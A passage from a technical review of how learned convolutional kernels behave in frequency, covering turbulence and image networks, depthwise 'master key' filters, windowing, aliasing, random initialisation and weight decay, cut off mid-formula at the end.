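In each retrained layer, only a few kernels changed substantially, and Subel and colleagues plotted the four that changed most. In layer 2, retraining turned eleven of the twelve kernels shown for the three pairs from relatively inactive kernels into clear low-pass filters. In layer 10, it turned inactive or complicated kernels into other complicated ones, which were often less coherent. Only some of these were recognisably band-pass or high-pass.

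To check that the spectra reflected what the kernels did, they gave the original and retrained networks the same input and compared the activations in one channel. With a new low-pass kernel in layer 2, the activations changed at large scales, up to about 20 cycles across the map, and stayed the same at smaller ones. A kernel this small can't be much more selective. A plain 5×5 average passes 78% of a wave with 10 cycles across the map, 27% of one with 20, and none of one with about 26. With a new high-pass kernel in layer 10, the activations changed mainly at small scales, and the activation function contributed to the change.

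This check supports reading individual deep kernels by their spectra, at least when a kernel changes a lot. But it covers only one example from each layer, and retraining also changed the other kernels in that layer. Copying a single new kernel into the original network would have isolated its effect.

Subel and colleagues argue that retraining layer 10 failed because it couldn't learn the low-pass filters needed for changes at large scales. They also perturbed the weights of shallow and deep layers in random directions and measured the error on the new flow. For layer 2 (together with layer 5 in the first pair), the error varied smoothly and was much lower than for deep layers, which suggests that training could adjust the shallow weights more easily. They caution that their results may apply only to these flows and this network, and that no complete theory explains which layers learn which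 scales.

### The same shapes in four ocean flows

Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, applied the same method to a simulated ocean with two layers of water. Their network has nine convolutional layers and 64×64 feature maps, and each hidden layer again has 4,096 kernels of size 5×5. They trained it separately on four flow regimes, two with eddies that had no preferred direction and two with long east–west jets.

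In all four regimes, the cluster centres in layer 2 were low-pass, Gabor-like and high-pass. Darman and colleagues note that these shapes alone don't distinguish one physical system from another. An untrained network's kernels might form similar clusters.

Darman and colleagues also located the highest peak in each kernel's spectrum. Most peaks were at the centre (low-pass) or in the corners (high-pass). Gabor-like kernels were less common and had no dominant orientation. Random kernels also peak unusually often at the centre and corners, which correspond to a constant input and a checkerboard. For these inputs, each weight is multiplied by either +1 or −1, so the response is a single real number, and its square varies more from kernel to kernel than at most other frequencies. The same is true of the finest horizontal and vertical stripes, which correspond to the midpoints of the spectrum's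 edges. They don't mention a concentration of peaks there, so training probably explains part of the pattern, but we can't tell how much without untrained kernels for comparison.

They then took the network trained on one of the eddy regimes and retrained only layer 2 for each of the other three flows. Before retraining, the network's activations on the new flows were too weak at every layer. Many kernels kept their peak frequency during retraining, and their response at that peak increased on average, which fits the rise in activations after retraining. Many of the kernels whose peak moved shifted to lower frequencies, which correspond to larger scales.

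This agrees with the new low-pass filters that Subel and colleagues found, but a moving peak is weaker evidence than a changed spectrum. Darman and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes one main peak per kernel, whereas some kernels have several significant peaks at different scales. In such kernels, as with the taps [1, 0, 0, 0, 1], a small change in the weights can move the highest peak to a distant frequency. Also, a peak that starts in a corner of the spectrum can only move to a lower frequency. Random changes of the same size would show how much of the downward shift is due to starting position.

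### Do filters become more low-pass with depth?

Togawa and Jin'no found that in pretrained image classifiers, kernels in early layers capture high frequencies, while those in deeper layers increasingly capture low ones. They report this trend for networks of their own design and for InceptionV3, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

"Low frequency" is relative to the resolution of the feature map, which these classifiers reduce in deeper layers. A wave at half the Nyquist frequency repeats every four positions. That is four pixels of the original image in the first layer, but 64 pixels in a map with one position for every 16 pixels. Deeper kernels would therefore respond to coarser patterns in the image even if kernels at every depth had identical frequency responses. Togawa and Jin'no's trend in the kernels' own responses adds to this effect.

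The turbulence results seem to differ from those for classifiers, since the layer-10 kernels that Subel and colleagues could label were band-pass or high-pass. However, those were the kernels that changed most in retraining, so they may not represent the whole layer. The tasks also differ, because a classifier can discard fine detail once it has identified an object, whereas the turbulence network has to output a detailed map.

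Togawa and Jin'no also removed kernels from trained networks to see which ones mattered. They concluded that kernels that have large weights and capture low frequencies are critical to performance. This shows that a kernel's frequency response is related to its importance, but large weights would make a kernel important whatever frequencies it passed. Separating the effect of frequency from that of weight size would require comparing the removal of low-pass and high-pass kernels with equally large weights.

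Even that comparison would have a flaw, because a low-pass kernel also passes the constant component of its feature map. If its weights add up to s and the map's average is m, removing the kernel shifts the whole output map by about s × m, so the next activation function sets different positions to zero. Accuracy could fall because of this shift rather than the loss of a slowly varying pattern. Replacing the kernel's output with its average value, instead of zero, would keep the constant component and test only the pattern.

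### How depth multiplies a small bias

A stack of layers can be strongly low-pass even if each layer's response is only slightly stronger at low frequencies. *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation* proves a result of this kind for decoders, which are networks that produce an image or another large map and whose feature maps never shrink. At each frequency, a layer multiplies the list of input channel values by a matrix of the kernels' responses at that frequency. Without activation functions, a stack of layers multiplies this list by each layer's matrix in turn. With one channel per layer, each matrix is a single complex number, and the stack's response is the product of these numbers.

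Suppose that the weights of a K×K kernel are independent random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected squared response of one layer is then

E|H(u, v)|² = K²σ² + μ²|B(u, v)|²,

where B is the response of a K×K array of ones. |B|² equals K⁴ for a constant input and falls to zero at certain higher frequencies. A mean other than zero, whether positive or negative, therefore favours low frequencies.

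This advantage compounds with depth. For 3×3 kernels with a mean of 0.3σ, the expected power of a constant input after one layer is 1.81 times that of a frequency where B is zero. After ten layers, the ratio is about 380. If the mean is zero, all frequencies are amplified equally on average at any depth. In this calculation, high frequencies are therefore weakened by the weights' non-zero mean, not by convolution itself.

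The formula alone doesn't support the paper's further conclusion that small kernels make the problem worse. A 1×1 kernel multiplies every frequency by the same number, so it doesn't weaken high frequencies relative to low ones. With μ and σ fixed, the response to a constant input grows with kernel size relative to the average response across frequencies.

Padding feature maps with zeros and upsampling (enlarging) them also change the spectrum, regardless of the kernels' shapes. The paper proves that padding strengthens low frequencies and that upsampling repeats the strong constant component at regularly spaced higher frequencies. Evenly spaced peaks in the spectrum of a decoder's feature map may therefore come from upsampling rather than from multi-band filters.

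The proofs ignore activation functions and assume that the weights are unrelated to one another, as they are at the start of training. The paper tested the formulas on ten-layer networks, including one with ReLU, by measuring the cosine similarity between predicted and actual magnitude spectra. It treats values above 0.8 as strong support. However, magnitudes are never negative, so even unrelated spectra score high. Two independent spectra of random complex Gaussian values would score about 0.79. The paper also says that its findings are hard to extend to image classifiers because the proofs don't cover max-pooling, a common way of shrinking feature maps.

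### One kernel per channel

Some networks have a design that makes deep kernels easier to interpret. A depthwise layer gives each input channel a single kernel and keeps the results separate. A layer of 1×1 kernels then mixes the channels. The two steps together give output channel i the spectrum

Y_i(u, v) = Σ W_ic H_c(u, v) X_c(u, v), summed over c,

where each W_ic is an ordinary number that doesn't depend on frequency. The network still adds up channels, and they can still cancel, but only after each kernel has produced its own feature map. H_c therefore describes exactly what the depthwise layer does to channel c.

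In an ordinary layer, an input channel has a different kernel for every output channel, and irregularities in one kernel can offset those in another. In a depthwise layer, every output that uses a channel shares the same kernel, so one might expect that kernel to have a more regular shape.

*Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) found the same few regular patterns in depthwise kernels at all depths. Most resembled a difference of Gaussians (a bright centre with a darker surround, or the reverse) or its derivatives, which respond to edges. Others were shaped like crosses. Random samples of ordinary kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet appeared to have no structure.

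To count the patterns, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each kernel with a single number. They counted a 7×7 kernel as recognised if its cosine dissimilarity from the best-matching reconstruction was below 0.3, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.7. They recognised 97% of the kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 95% in ConvNeXt Tiny, 81% in HorNet Tiny, 79% in MogaNet Small and 57% in ConvMixer.

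Untrained kernels would almost never pass this test, because 49 independent random weights very rarely correlate that well with any of a small family of patterns. Training has clearly shaped these deep kernels. But a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of a kernel's variance unexplained, so a recognised kernel can still be quite noisy.

The autoencoder also ignores a kernel's average weight, so it can't detect an extra band at zero frequency. The correlation in the Gabor fits of Bertoni and colleagues has the same limitation.

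A kernel can also look regular and still fit none of the simple frequency labels. One example is the cross, which becomes more common with depth in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny and makes up almost all of the recognised patterns in the last layer. Babaiee and colleagues suggest that a cross is roughly the sum of a horizontal and a vertical ridge. Such a kernel also has a cross-shaped spectrum, so it passes horizontal and vertical stripes of many widths but largely blocks diagonal ones.

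### Eight patterns instead of thousands

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, tested how much the remaining details of depthwise kernels matter. They searched for a small set of patterns that could replace the learned kernels and settled on eight. They replaced each kernel with a × (one of the eight patterns) + b, choosing a and b to fit the kernel as closely as possible. This reduces the 49 weights of a kernel to two numbers and a choice of pattern.

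They also trained new networks in which the depthwise layers kept the eight patterns fixed and learned only a bias, while the 1×1 mixing layers trained as usual. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet. The learned ConvNeXt V2 kernels in the second column come from networks with an extra pretraining stage, so it is fairer to compare the fixed patterns with ordinary training.

| Network (number of depthwise kernels) | Learned kernels | Replaced by eight patterns | Ordinary training | Trained with eight fixed patterns |
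|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico (2,944) | 80.3% | 73.1% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny (6,624) | 83.0% | 76.7% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large (27,072) | 85.8% | 81.2% | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny (11,488) | 82.3% | 76.0% | 82.3% | 81.8% |

Replacing the kernels without further training lowers accuracy by 4.6 to 7.2 points in these networks, so a network that has adapted to the irregular details depends on them. But a network trained with the eight patterns from the start does about as well as one that learns its own kernels, so the irregular details are not necessary for good accuracy, provided the mixing layers can adapt.

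Fixed patterns helped most when there was little training data. A small ConvNeXt trained on 2,040 photographs of flowers reached 77.7% accuracy with the eight patterns and 66.0% with learned kernels. Trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, it reached 96.3% with the patterns and 96.9% with learned kernels. These results fit the view of SincNet's designers that scarce data is one reason for irregular filters in sound networks.

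*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) models the eight patterns as familiar filters: one Gaussian blur, one sharpening filter, two derivatives of a Gaussian, and four differences between neighbouring positions with very little smoothing. A Gaussian derivative, like the Sobel filter, is band-pass in one direction and low-pass in the other. Networks with these idealised filters were almost as accurate as those with learned ones.

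Lindeberg and colleagues consider the constant b inessential because the network's bias terms can compensate for it. This isn't generally true. Adding b to every weight adds b times the local sum of the feature map to the filter's output, and that sum varies from place to place, so a constant bias can't remove it.

In an earlier paper, *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues argue that deep depthwise filters stay general across datasets and architectures rather than specialising in particular classes. If so, a deep kernel's frequency response may be easy to label but reveal little about the task.

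Keeping the channels separate probably makes deep kernels more regular, but the comparison with ordinary networks doesn't prove it. Most of the depthwise kernels in the counts above are 7×7, while VGG and ResNet mainly use 3×3 kernels, on which the autoencoder worked poorly. Kernel size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Babaiee and colleagues used k-means to find similar patterns in MobileNetV3's 3×3 depthwise kernels. But ConvMixer is also depthwise, and its kernels were noisier, with 43% unrecognised. A direct test would be to train the same network twice, once with ordinary kernels and once with depthwise kernels of the same size, and compare the kernels' spectra.

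## How much irregularity comes from short kernels and subsampling?

Kernel size limits the shapes that a frequency response can take, whatever the layer and the training data. A filter with N taps has N adjustable numbers, and its squared magnitude is a sum of N terms:

|H(ω)|² = r₀ + 2r₁ cos ω + 2r₂ cos 2ω + … + 2r_(N−1) cos((N − 1)ω),

where r_k adds up the products of all pairs of taps that lie k places apart. Even the fastest term completes only (N − 1)/2 cycles between zero and the Nyquist frequency, so a short filter always has a smooth response. The response has at most N/2 peaks, rounded up and counting any at the two ends. By a classical theorem of Marcel Riesz, it also needs at least 1/(N − 1) of the Nyquist frequency to fall from its highest peak to zero. The taps [1, 0, 0, 0, 1] reach both limits, with three peaks and a zero a quarter of the Nyquist frequency away from each.

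### Too blunt, or too much room

| Kernel | Spacing of unpadded DFT points | Most peaks possible | Shortest fall from highest peak to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 taps (one direction of a 3×3 kernel) | 2/3 of the Nyquist frequency | 2 | 1/2 of the Nyquist frequency |
| 10 taps at 16,000 samples per second | 1,600 Hz | 5 | 889 Hz |
| 251 taps at 16,000 samples per second | 64 Hz | 126 | 32 Hz |

A 3×3 kernel has too few frequency points for standard summaries to work. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) points out that the nine points of its DFT lie at only three distances from the centre (0, 1 and √2), so the usual averaging over rings leaves some rings empty. Such a kernel also separates frequencies poorly, with or without zero-padding. For example, the response of the band-pass kernel [1, 0, −1]/2 stays within 3 dB of its peak over half the frequency range, from a quarter to three quarters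 of the Nyquist frequency.

Ten taps at 16,000 samples per second aren't much better, because a steady wave that fills all ten has a 3 dB bandwidth of about 1,400 hertz. The formula for human hearing that Haider and colleagues use gives a bandwidth of about 133 hertz at a centre frequency of 1,000 hertz, and a filter that narrow needs roughly 120 taps. Their filter bank has a maximum kernel length, so at low frequencies, where matching the ear's bandwidth would require longer kernels, it uses evenly spaced bands of equal width. With a shorter maximum, these bands cover more of the frequency range.

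Kernels in audio networks are often far shorter than the filters engineers design. Haider and colleagues give 10 to 100 milliseconds as the typical length of a designed filter, or 160 to 1,600 taps at a 16 kHz sampling rate. The speech-separation network Conv-TasNet uses 16 taps by default, and the speech models wav2vec and WavLM use 2 to 10. Short kernels need less computation and often perform better, while long ones can be numerically unstable and may overfit when data is scarce. Networks with short kernels cover longer stretches of sound by stacking layers.

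People who call learned filters irregular may mean that their responses are too broad to select a band or that they have too many peaks. Short kernels cause the first problem, but a filter needs more taps to have more peaks. The noisy filters in Ravanelli and Bengio's ordinary network had 251 taps and the spiky ones that Zeghidour and colleagues trained had 401, so short kernels can't be the reason for their shape. Kernel length also doesn't explain why several of wav2vec 2.0's ten-tap filters have more than one band, since ten taps are enough to produce a single broad peak.

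### Ripples from cutting a filter short

Cutting an ideal band-pass filter short causes the ripples and spectral leakage (passage of frequencies outside the band) that SincNet's window reduces. Keeping only N taps multiplies the infinite list by a rectangle that is 1 over those taps and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two lists convolves their transforms, so the ideal response, with its vertical edges, gets smeared by the transform of the rectangle,

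D(ω) = sin(Nω/2) / sin(ω/2).

This function has a central peak of height N and smaller peaks on both sides, which put ripples into the filter's response.

The frequency response of a taper such as SincNet's Hamming window has much lower side peaks than the rectangle's but a wider central peak. The table compares the two windows as low-pass filters. Multiplying a wave by either window shifts that window's response to the wave's frequency and adds a mirror image, which matters mainly in very short filters.

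| | Rectangle | Hamming |
|---|---|---|
| 7 taps: down 3 dB at | 0.13 of the Nyquist frequency | 0.20 |
| 7 taps: first zero at | 0.29 of the Nyquist frequency | 0.80 |
| 7 taps: highest response after that, relative to the main peak | 23% | 2.6% |
| 251 taps at 16,000 samples per second: down 3 dB at | 28 Hz | 41 Hz |
| 251 taps: first zero at | 64 Hz | 128 Hz |
| 251 taps: highest response after that, relative to the main peak | 22% (−13 dB) | 0.7% (−43 dB) |

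For an ideal band much wider than 64 hertz, the largest ripple outside the band is about 9% of its height with a rectangular window and 0.2% with a Hamming window. These figures are lower than those in the table because neighbouring side peaks have opposite signs and partly cancel. Adding taps moves the 9% ripple closer to the edge of the band but doesn't shrink it. So in a long filter, a second peak half as high as the first does not come from truncating a filter with one clean band.

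The ripples are part of the filter's real response, not a measurement error. In a recording, leakage is a measurement error because the sound continued before and after the recorded stretch. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025), a paper on gravitational-wave data, describes the usual remedy of fading out the ends of the data with a window, which loses some signal power. A trained kernel is zero beyond its ends, so applying a window before plotting would show the response of a different filter from the one the network uses.

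### Tapered kernels in image classifiers

Tomen and van Gemert (2021), in *Spectral Leakage and Rethinking the Kernel Size in CNNs*, tested whether leakage hurts image classifiers. They multiplied every kernel by a two-dimensional Hamming window during training, and used larger kernels than usual because tapering a very small one makes little sense. For seven taps, their formula gives window values of about 0.09, 0.32, 0.77, 1, 0.77, 0.32 and 0.09 in each direction, so each corner of a 7×7 kernel is multiplied by 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.008.

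None of these weights is zero, so training can still produce any 7×7 kernel, but the window makes some kernels much harder to reach. It scales down both a tap and the gradient that adjusts it, so with plain gradient descent, a corner tap of the resulting kernel moves about 17,000 times more slowly than the centre tap for the same gradient. An ordinary network could also learn tapered kernels without a window.

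Tomen and van Gemert first checked whether ordinary training produces tapered kernels. They trained a network with one convolutional layer to predict the magnitude spectrum of 32×32 images, each the sum of three random waves. With ordinary 7×7 kernels, its predictions contained leakage around the correct frequencies. With windowed 11×11 kernels, the leakage far from those frequencies disappeared and the error was lower, which they attribute partly to the larger kernels. Tapering may also have been a disadvantage for the ordinary network, because it widens the main peak of a seven-tap filter by about 60%.

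They then trained classifiers with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Kernel size | Ordinary | Windowed | Ordinary, attacked | Windowed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 84.9% | 85.8% | 24.9% | 23.2% |
| 7×7 | 83.4% | 86.4% | 20.1% | 32.6% |
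| 9×9 | 81.3% | 86.6% | 18.2% | 27.9% |

Windowing made the 7×7 and 9×9 networks clearly more robust, but not the 5×5 network. DeepFool stopped after at most 100 steps, so an image may have survived only because the search failed. An attack that shifts and rotates the images without using the network's gradients gave a similar pattern. In the mildest version of this attack, accuracy was 53.0% with windowed 7×7 kernels and 44.6% with ordinary ones.

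On ImageNet, Tomen and van Gemert replaced the kernels of six ResNet and VGG networks with windowed 7×7 kernels. Accuracy was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points higher than in the standard versions, and 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than with unwindowed 7×7 kernels. ResNet34, for example, reached 74.5% with windowed kernels, 73.1% in its standard form and 72.2% with unwindowed 7×7 kernels. The gain over the standard networks requires more computation, because a 7×7 kernel needs more than five times as many multiplications as a 3×3 one.

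The experiments show that tapering helps, but they don't show that it helps by reducing leakage. A taper also concentrates each kernel on its centre, as does using a smaller kernel. On CIFAR-10, shrinking unwindowed kernels from 7×7 to 5×5 raised accuracy by 1.6 points, about half of the 3.0 points gained by windowing the 7×7 kernels. Unwindowed kernels were most accurate at 3×3, although windowed 7×7 and 9×9 kernels were more accurate still. Hann and Blackman windows performed no differently from Hamming, although the three suppress leakage by different amounts. Tomen and van Gemert suggest another possible reason for the gain: the convolutions in their windowed ResNet18 were closer to orthogonal, meaning that their outputs overlapped less.

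Their best evidence for leakage comes from MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits with little high-frequency content. Windowing brought little or no gain on the original images, but it helped significantly when they shrank the images to 14×14, which raises the share of high frequencies. However, a 7×7 kernel in the first layer also covers a much larger part of a 14×14 image, so the extra gain could instead come from restricting kernels that are too large.

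### Stride folds the frequency axis

A layer with a stride of 4 keeps only every fourth output, so the highest frequency it can represent is a quarter of the original Nyquist frequency. Faster waves turn into slower ones. At 16,000 samples per second, the new limit is 2,000 hertz, and tones at 800, 3,200, 4,800 and 7,200 hertz all produce the samples of an 800-hertz tone. This is aliasing. If Z = HX is the spectrum of the filter's full output over N positions, the spectrum after keeping every fourth sample is

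Y[q] = ¼ (Z[q] + Z[q + N/4] + Z[q + N/2] + Z[q + 3N/4]).

*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) gives the version for images, where each output frequency is the average of 16 input frequencies at this stride.

The plotted frequency response depends only on the filter's weights, not on the stride, so subsampling can't directly make a plot look irregular. The plot shows which input frequencies the filter passes, but subsampling can change the frequencies at which the next layer receives them. For example, the output of a clean band-pass filter centred on 3,200 hertz can reach the next layer as an 800-hertz signal.

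Folding doesn't always lose information. If a filter passes only frequencies between 2,000 and 4,000 hertz, they land between 0 and 2,000 hertz in reverse order, without overlapping. But if a filter has bands at 800 and 3,200 hertz, both land at 800 hertz, and that channel alone isn't enough to separate them. Ripples outside a band also fold, so leakage adds to aliasing.

Networks for raw sound usually subsample early because their inputs are long. *Wav2Letter* (2016), a speech recogniser, puts its strides in the first layers for speed, after tests suggested that the overall stride mattered more than where it was applied. Generated sound can itself contain aliasing. *WaveCycleGAN2* (2019) reports visible aliasing in waveforms from an earlier speech generator that used strided convolutions, even though listeners had rated the naturalness of that generator's speech above 4 on average.

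The standard remedy is to apply a low-pass filter before dropping samples. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) notes that this blurring reduces aliasing but can't remove it entirely, partly because the blur filters are also short. It therefore takes the DFT of the feature map, deletes the high frequencies and transforms back. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) found that this sharp cutoff causes ripples in the feature map, just as truncating a filter in space causes ripples in its frequency response. It softened the cutoff by applying a Hamming window to the frequencies.

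To test whether ordinary networks learn to avoid aliasing, Ribeiro and Schön examined the seven points where ResNet34 subsamples its feature maps. They counted a frequency as aliased if a higher frequency that folds onto it contributed more than a tenth of the largest magnitude in the subsampled spectrum. About half of all components were aliased, and in most of those, several frequencies had mixed. The proportion aliased was almost the same for correctly and incorrectly classified photographs.

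That comparison shows that aliasing doesn't explain which photographs the network gets wrong. Aliasing could still be harmful, because every photograph goes through the same layers, and the network might classify all the photographs better without it. Ribeiro and Schön cite work by Zhang in which adding anti-aliasing filters made a network more robust and more accurate.

They suggest that a network can tolerate aliasing because it has many channels. If one filter passes 800 and 3,200 hertz at strengths of 1 and 0.5, and another passes them at 0.5 and 1, the two outputs contain different mixtures of the same two waves, and a later layer can solve for both. This explanation fits a test in which networks had to tell apart 400 wave patterns, where adding channels improved accuracy but adding layers did not. AlexNet has enough channels in principle, since its first layer produces 64 numbers for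 every 4×4 block of pixels, which contains 48.

### When max pooling makes the folding harmless

In AlexNet, a max-pooling layer follows the first convolution and its activation function. It keeps the largest value in each 3×3 group of neighbouring outputs. Leterme and colleagues showed that for many striped filters, this step largely undoes the effect of folding.

Near each position, the output of a narrow band-pass filter is roughly M cos θ, where M is the local strength of the stripes and θ is their phase. M changes slowly, while θ depends on where the stripes lie. Because the stride is 4, moving one output to the right or down changes θ by four times the filter's frequency in that direction. If the nine phases in a pooling group are spread around the circle, at least one cosine is close to 1, so the largest value is close to M. The pooled output then measures the strength of the stripes,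 regardless of their frequency after subsampling.

Pooling fails when the pooled outputs all have the same phase. For example, if vertical stripes repeat every four pixels, a stride of 4 lands on the same part of the stripe each time, so all nine outputs are equal, and their maximum can be anything from −M to M. Shifting the image horizontally by two pixels reverses the sign of that maximum.

Leterme and colleagues derived a formula for the expected squared gap between the pooled output and M. Relative to M², it gives

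- 150% if all nine phases coincide
- 23% if they take two opposite values
- 5% if they take three evenly spaced values
- less than 0.1% if all nine are evenly spaced.

The gap is small for most frequencies, and the frequencies where it is large form a regular pattern. The test of this prediction used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a fixed bank of oriented band-pass wavelet filters. A one-pixel shift changed the pooled outputs most at roughly the frequencies where the formula predicts a large gap.

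The argument requires a narrow band, because otherwise M changes too much within a group of nine outputs. Leterme and colleagues' bound also rests on a conjecture they didn't prove, and they tested it on wavelets instead of trained filters. In AlexNet, it could apply to the 26 striped filters, but on average a third of their energy lies outside the assumed band. Smooth colour blobs are mostly safe because they average over many pixels. An 11-tap average first reaches zero at 0.18 of the Nyquist frequency, below the folding point at 0.25, so most of what it passes doesn't fold. Neither argument covers the filters with no clear shape, and their outputs are the most likely to mix frequencies that the network can separate only by comparing channels.

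## How much irregularity is left over from random initialisation?

Before training, a filter is a list of random numbers, and its frequency response already looks noisy and multi-band. If training leaves some of that randomness in place, the trained filter's response will have irregularities that have nothing to do with the task.

### What an untrained filter looks like

If a filter has N independent Gaussian taps with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its response at any frequency of the unpadded DFT between zero and the Nyquist frequency is C − iS, where C and S are the cosine- and sine-weighted sums of the taps. These sums are independent Gaussians, each with variance Nσ²/2. The power |H|² = C² + S² therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean Nσ², and the chance that it exceeds t times its mean is e^(−t).

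The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so large differences in power between neighbouring frequencies are normal. A filter with 251 taps has 125 DFT frequencies above zero, and their powers are independent. The expected value of the largest power is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/125, or about 5.4, times the mean, and that of the smallest is 1/125 of the mean, which is 28 dB lower.

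| Taps | DFT frequencies above zero | Strongest power, relative to the mean | Weakest power, relative to the mean | Frequencies within 3 dB of the strongest (including it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 3.1 | 1/12 | 3 |
| 251 | 125 | 5.4 | 1/125 | 10 |
| 2,501 | 1,250 | 7.7 | 1/1,250 | 31 |

Making a randomly initialised filter longer doesn't make its frequency response smoother, because the extra taps add new frequencies between the old ones, and the power at each new frequency is just as random. Similarly, a longer recording of noise gives a finer spectrum but not a smoother one. The result also doesn't depend much on the Gaussian assumption, since the response of a long filter adds up hundreds of weights and is nearly Gaussian whatever their distribution.

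In a randomly initialised filter with 251 taps, the ten frequencies within 3 dB of the peak lie at random positions, so most of them form separate bands. The noisy and multi-band filters that Ravanelli and Bengio showed also had 251 taps, and an untrained filter could produce similar plots. They didn't publish the starting weights, so we can't tell how much of the noise was there before training.

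Random filters can be useful. The survey *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing Parts* (2022) cites work showing that convolution followed by pooling can be frequency-selective even with random weights.

### Random filter banks and tonal sounds

Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2023), in *Instabilities in Convnets for Raw Audio*, worked out how much energy a whole bank of random filters passes on. Energy here means the sum of squared values. For an input x and a bank Φ of J filters with T Gaussian taps each, the output energy has

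mean = JTσ²‖x‖²

variance = 2Jσ⁴ Σ (T − |τ|) R(τ)², summed over shifts τ from −T to T.

The autocorrelation R(τ) measures how closely the input matches a copy of itself shifted by τ samples. Setting σ² = 1/(JT) makes the output energy equal the input energy on average, but individual random banks deviate from this. The deviation is larger for signals that repeat, such as vowels and musical notes, because their autocorrelation stays high over many shifts.

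For example, with 80 filters of 251 taps each, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1% of the input energy for a single click and about 11% for a steady tone. A click contains all frequencies equally, so its output energy averages over all the peaks and dips in the filters' responses. A tone contains only one frequency, so its output energy averages only over the 80 filters. Longer filters therefore reduce the deviation for the click but not for the tone.

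Haider and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random banks and applying them to recordings of a snare drum, speech and a flute. The output energy varied least for the drum and most for the flute. By contrast, in a fully connected layer with random Gaussian weights, where every output has its own weight for every input value, the variance of the output energy depends only on the energy of the input.

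They also studied the condition number κ, the largest ratio of output to input energy over all possible inputs divided by the smallest. A bank with κ = 1 treats all inputs equally. For long filters, they propose the estimate

κ ≈ (1 + 2√(ln T / J)) / (1 − 2√(ln T / J)), for J > 4 ln T.

This gives a condition number κ of about 3.2 for 80 filters with 251 taps, 6.8 for 40 filters of the same length, and 10.9 for 40 filters with 1,024 taps. Their simulations confirmed that κ is highest for banks with few long filters. To keep κ roughly constant as the filters get longer, the number of filters has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of their length.

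The ISAC bank, a designed bank that Haider and colleagues published in 2025, does much better than a random one. It has κ = 1.05 with 40 filters of up to 128 taps, even though it keeps only every sixth output. The formula gives about 5.6 for a random bank of that size. However, κ describes the bank as a whole. Adding random filters lowers κ but leaves each filter as noisy as before.

The theory applies only before training starts. In preliminary experiments, Haider and colleagues found that training did not compensate for the instability, but they say that establishing a link to trained networks requires further work.

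### How starting values survive training

Training changes a filter's response only at frequencies that the data contain. In the first layer, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the response at frequency q is proportional to

X[q]* G[q],

where X is the spectrum of the input, the star marks the complex conjugate, and G is the spectrum of the error signal that comes back from the later layers. If the input has a small amplitude at q, the gradient there is small too. If the amplitude is zero in all the training data, the gradient is zero whatever the rest of the network looks like.

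Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved the case of a single linear layer with a squared-error loss. They split the weights along the principal components of the input, which are directions in which the data vary independently of one another. Leaving out the effect of noise in the training targets, the weight z along one component approaches its target z̄ as

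z̄ − z(t) = (z̄ − z(0)) e^(−λt/τ),

where λ is the variance of the data along that component and τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. A component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as long to learn. Where λ = 0, the weight keeps its starting value forever, and Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace. In sound and images, the principal components are roughly waves, so λ is roughly the power of the data at each frequency.

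A layer can also have frozen directions because there are fewer training examples than weights. That is unlikely in the first layer of a convolutional network, because the filter is applied to a new stretch of input at every position. With a stride of 1, one second of speech at 16,000 samples per second contains nearly 16,000 overlapping stretches. An empty frequency range is a more plausible cause. For example, speech recorded at 8,000 samples per second and later converted to 16,000 contains nothing above 4,000 hertz. A long filter trained on it would largely keep its random response in the upper half of the range. A three-tap filter couldn't, because its response is too smooth.

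Such leftovers can affect the output only when new inputs don't have the same gap. *Minnorm training* (2018) tested this in three-layer linear networks with 300 hidden units and only 150 training examples. After ordinary gradient descent, the error on new data depended on the size of the starting weights. A training method that also minimised the size of the weights removed this dependence.

### What weight decay removes

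Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, regardless of the data. With learning rate η and decay strength d, a weight that receives no other gradient is multiplied by 1 − ηd at each step, so after n steps about e^(−ηdn) of its initial value remains.

After 100,000 steps with a decay strength of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.001, the exponent is −0.05 and 95% of the starting value remains. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 changes the exponent to −5 and leaves 0.7%. Weight decay therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's starting values have gone. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, speeds up the decay. At the common setting of 0.9, it makes the effective learning rate about ten times larger, so 61% remains instead of 95% at a learning rate of 0.001.

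The size of the learned part also affects whether the remainder is visible in a plot. Suppose that training gives a 251-tap filter a clean band whose peak is ten times the root-mean-square response of the starting weights. Without decay, the strongest leftover peak is about √5.4, or 2.3, times that root-mean-square response. This makes it about 23% as high as the band, which is easy to see on a linear plot. If decay leaves 0.7% of the starting values, the same peak is 0.16% as high as the band, or 56 dB below it.

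Where the data do have some power, weight decay and the gradient work against each other. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, analysed linear convolutional networks in which each kernel is as large as the image. For a single layer with a squared-error loss, the fully trained response at a given frequency is

H = H₀ × p / (p + d),

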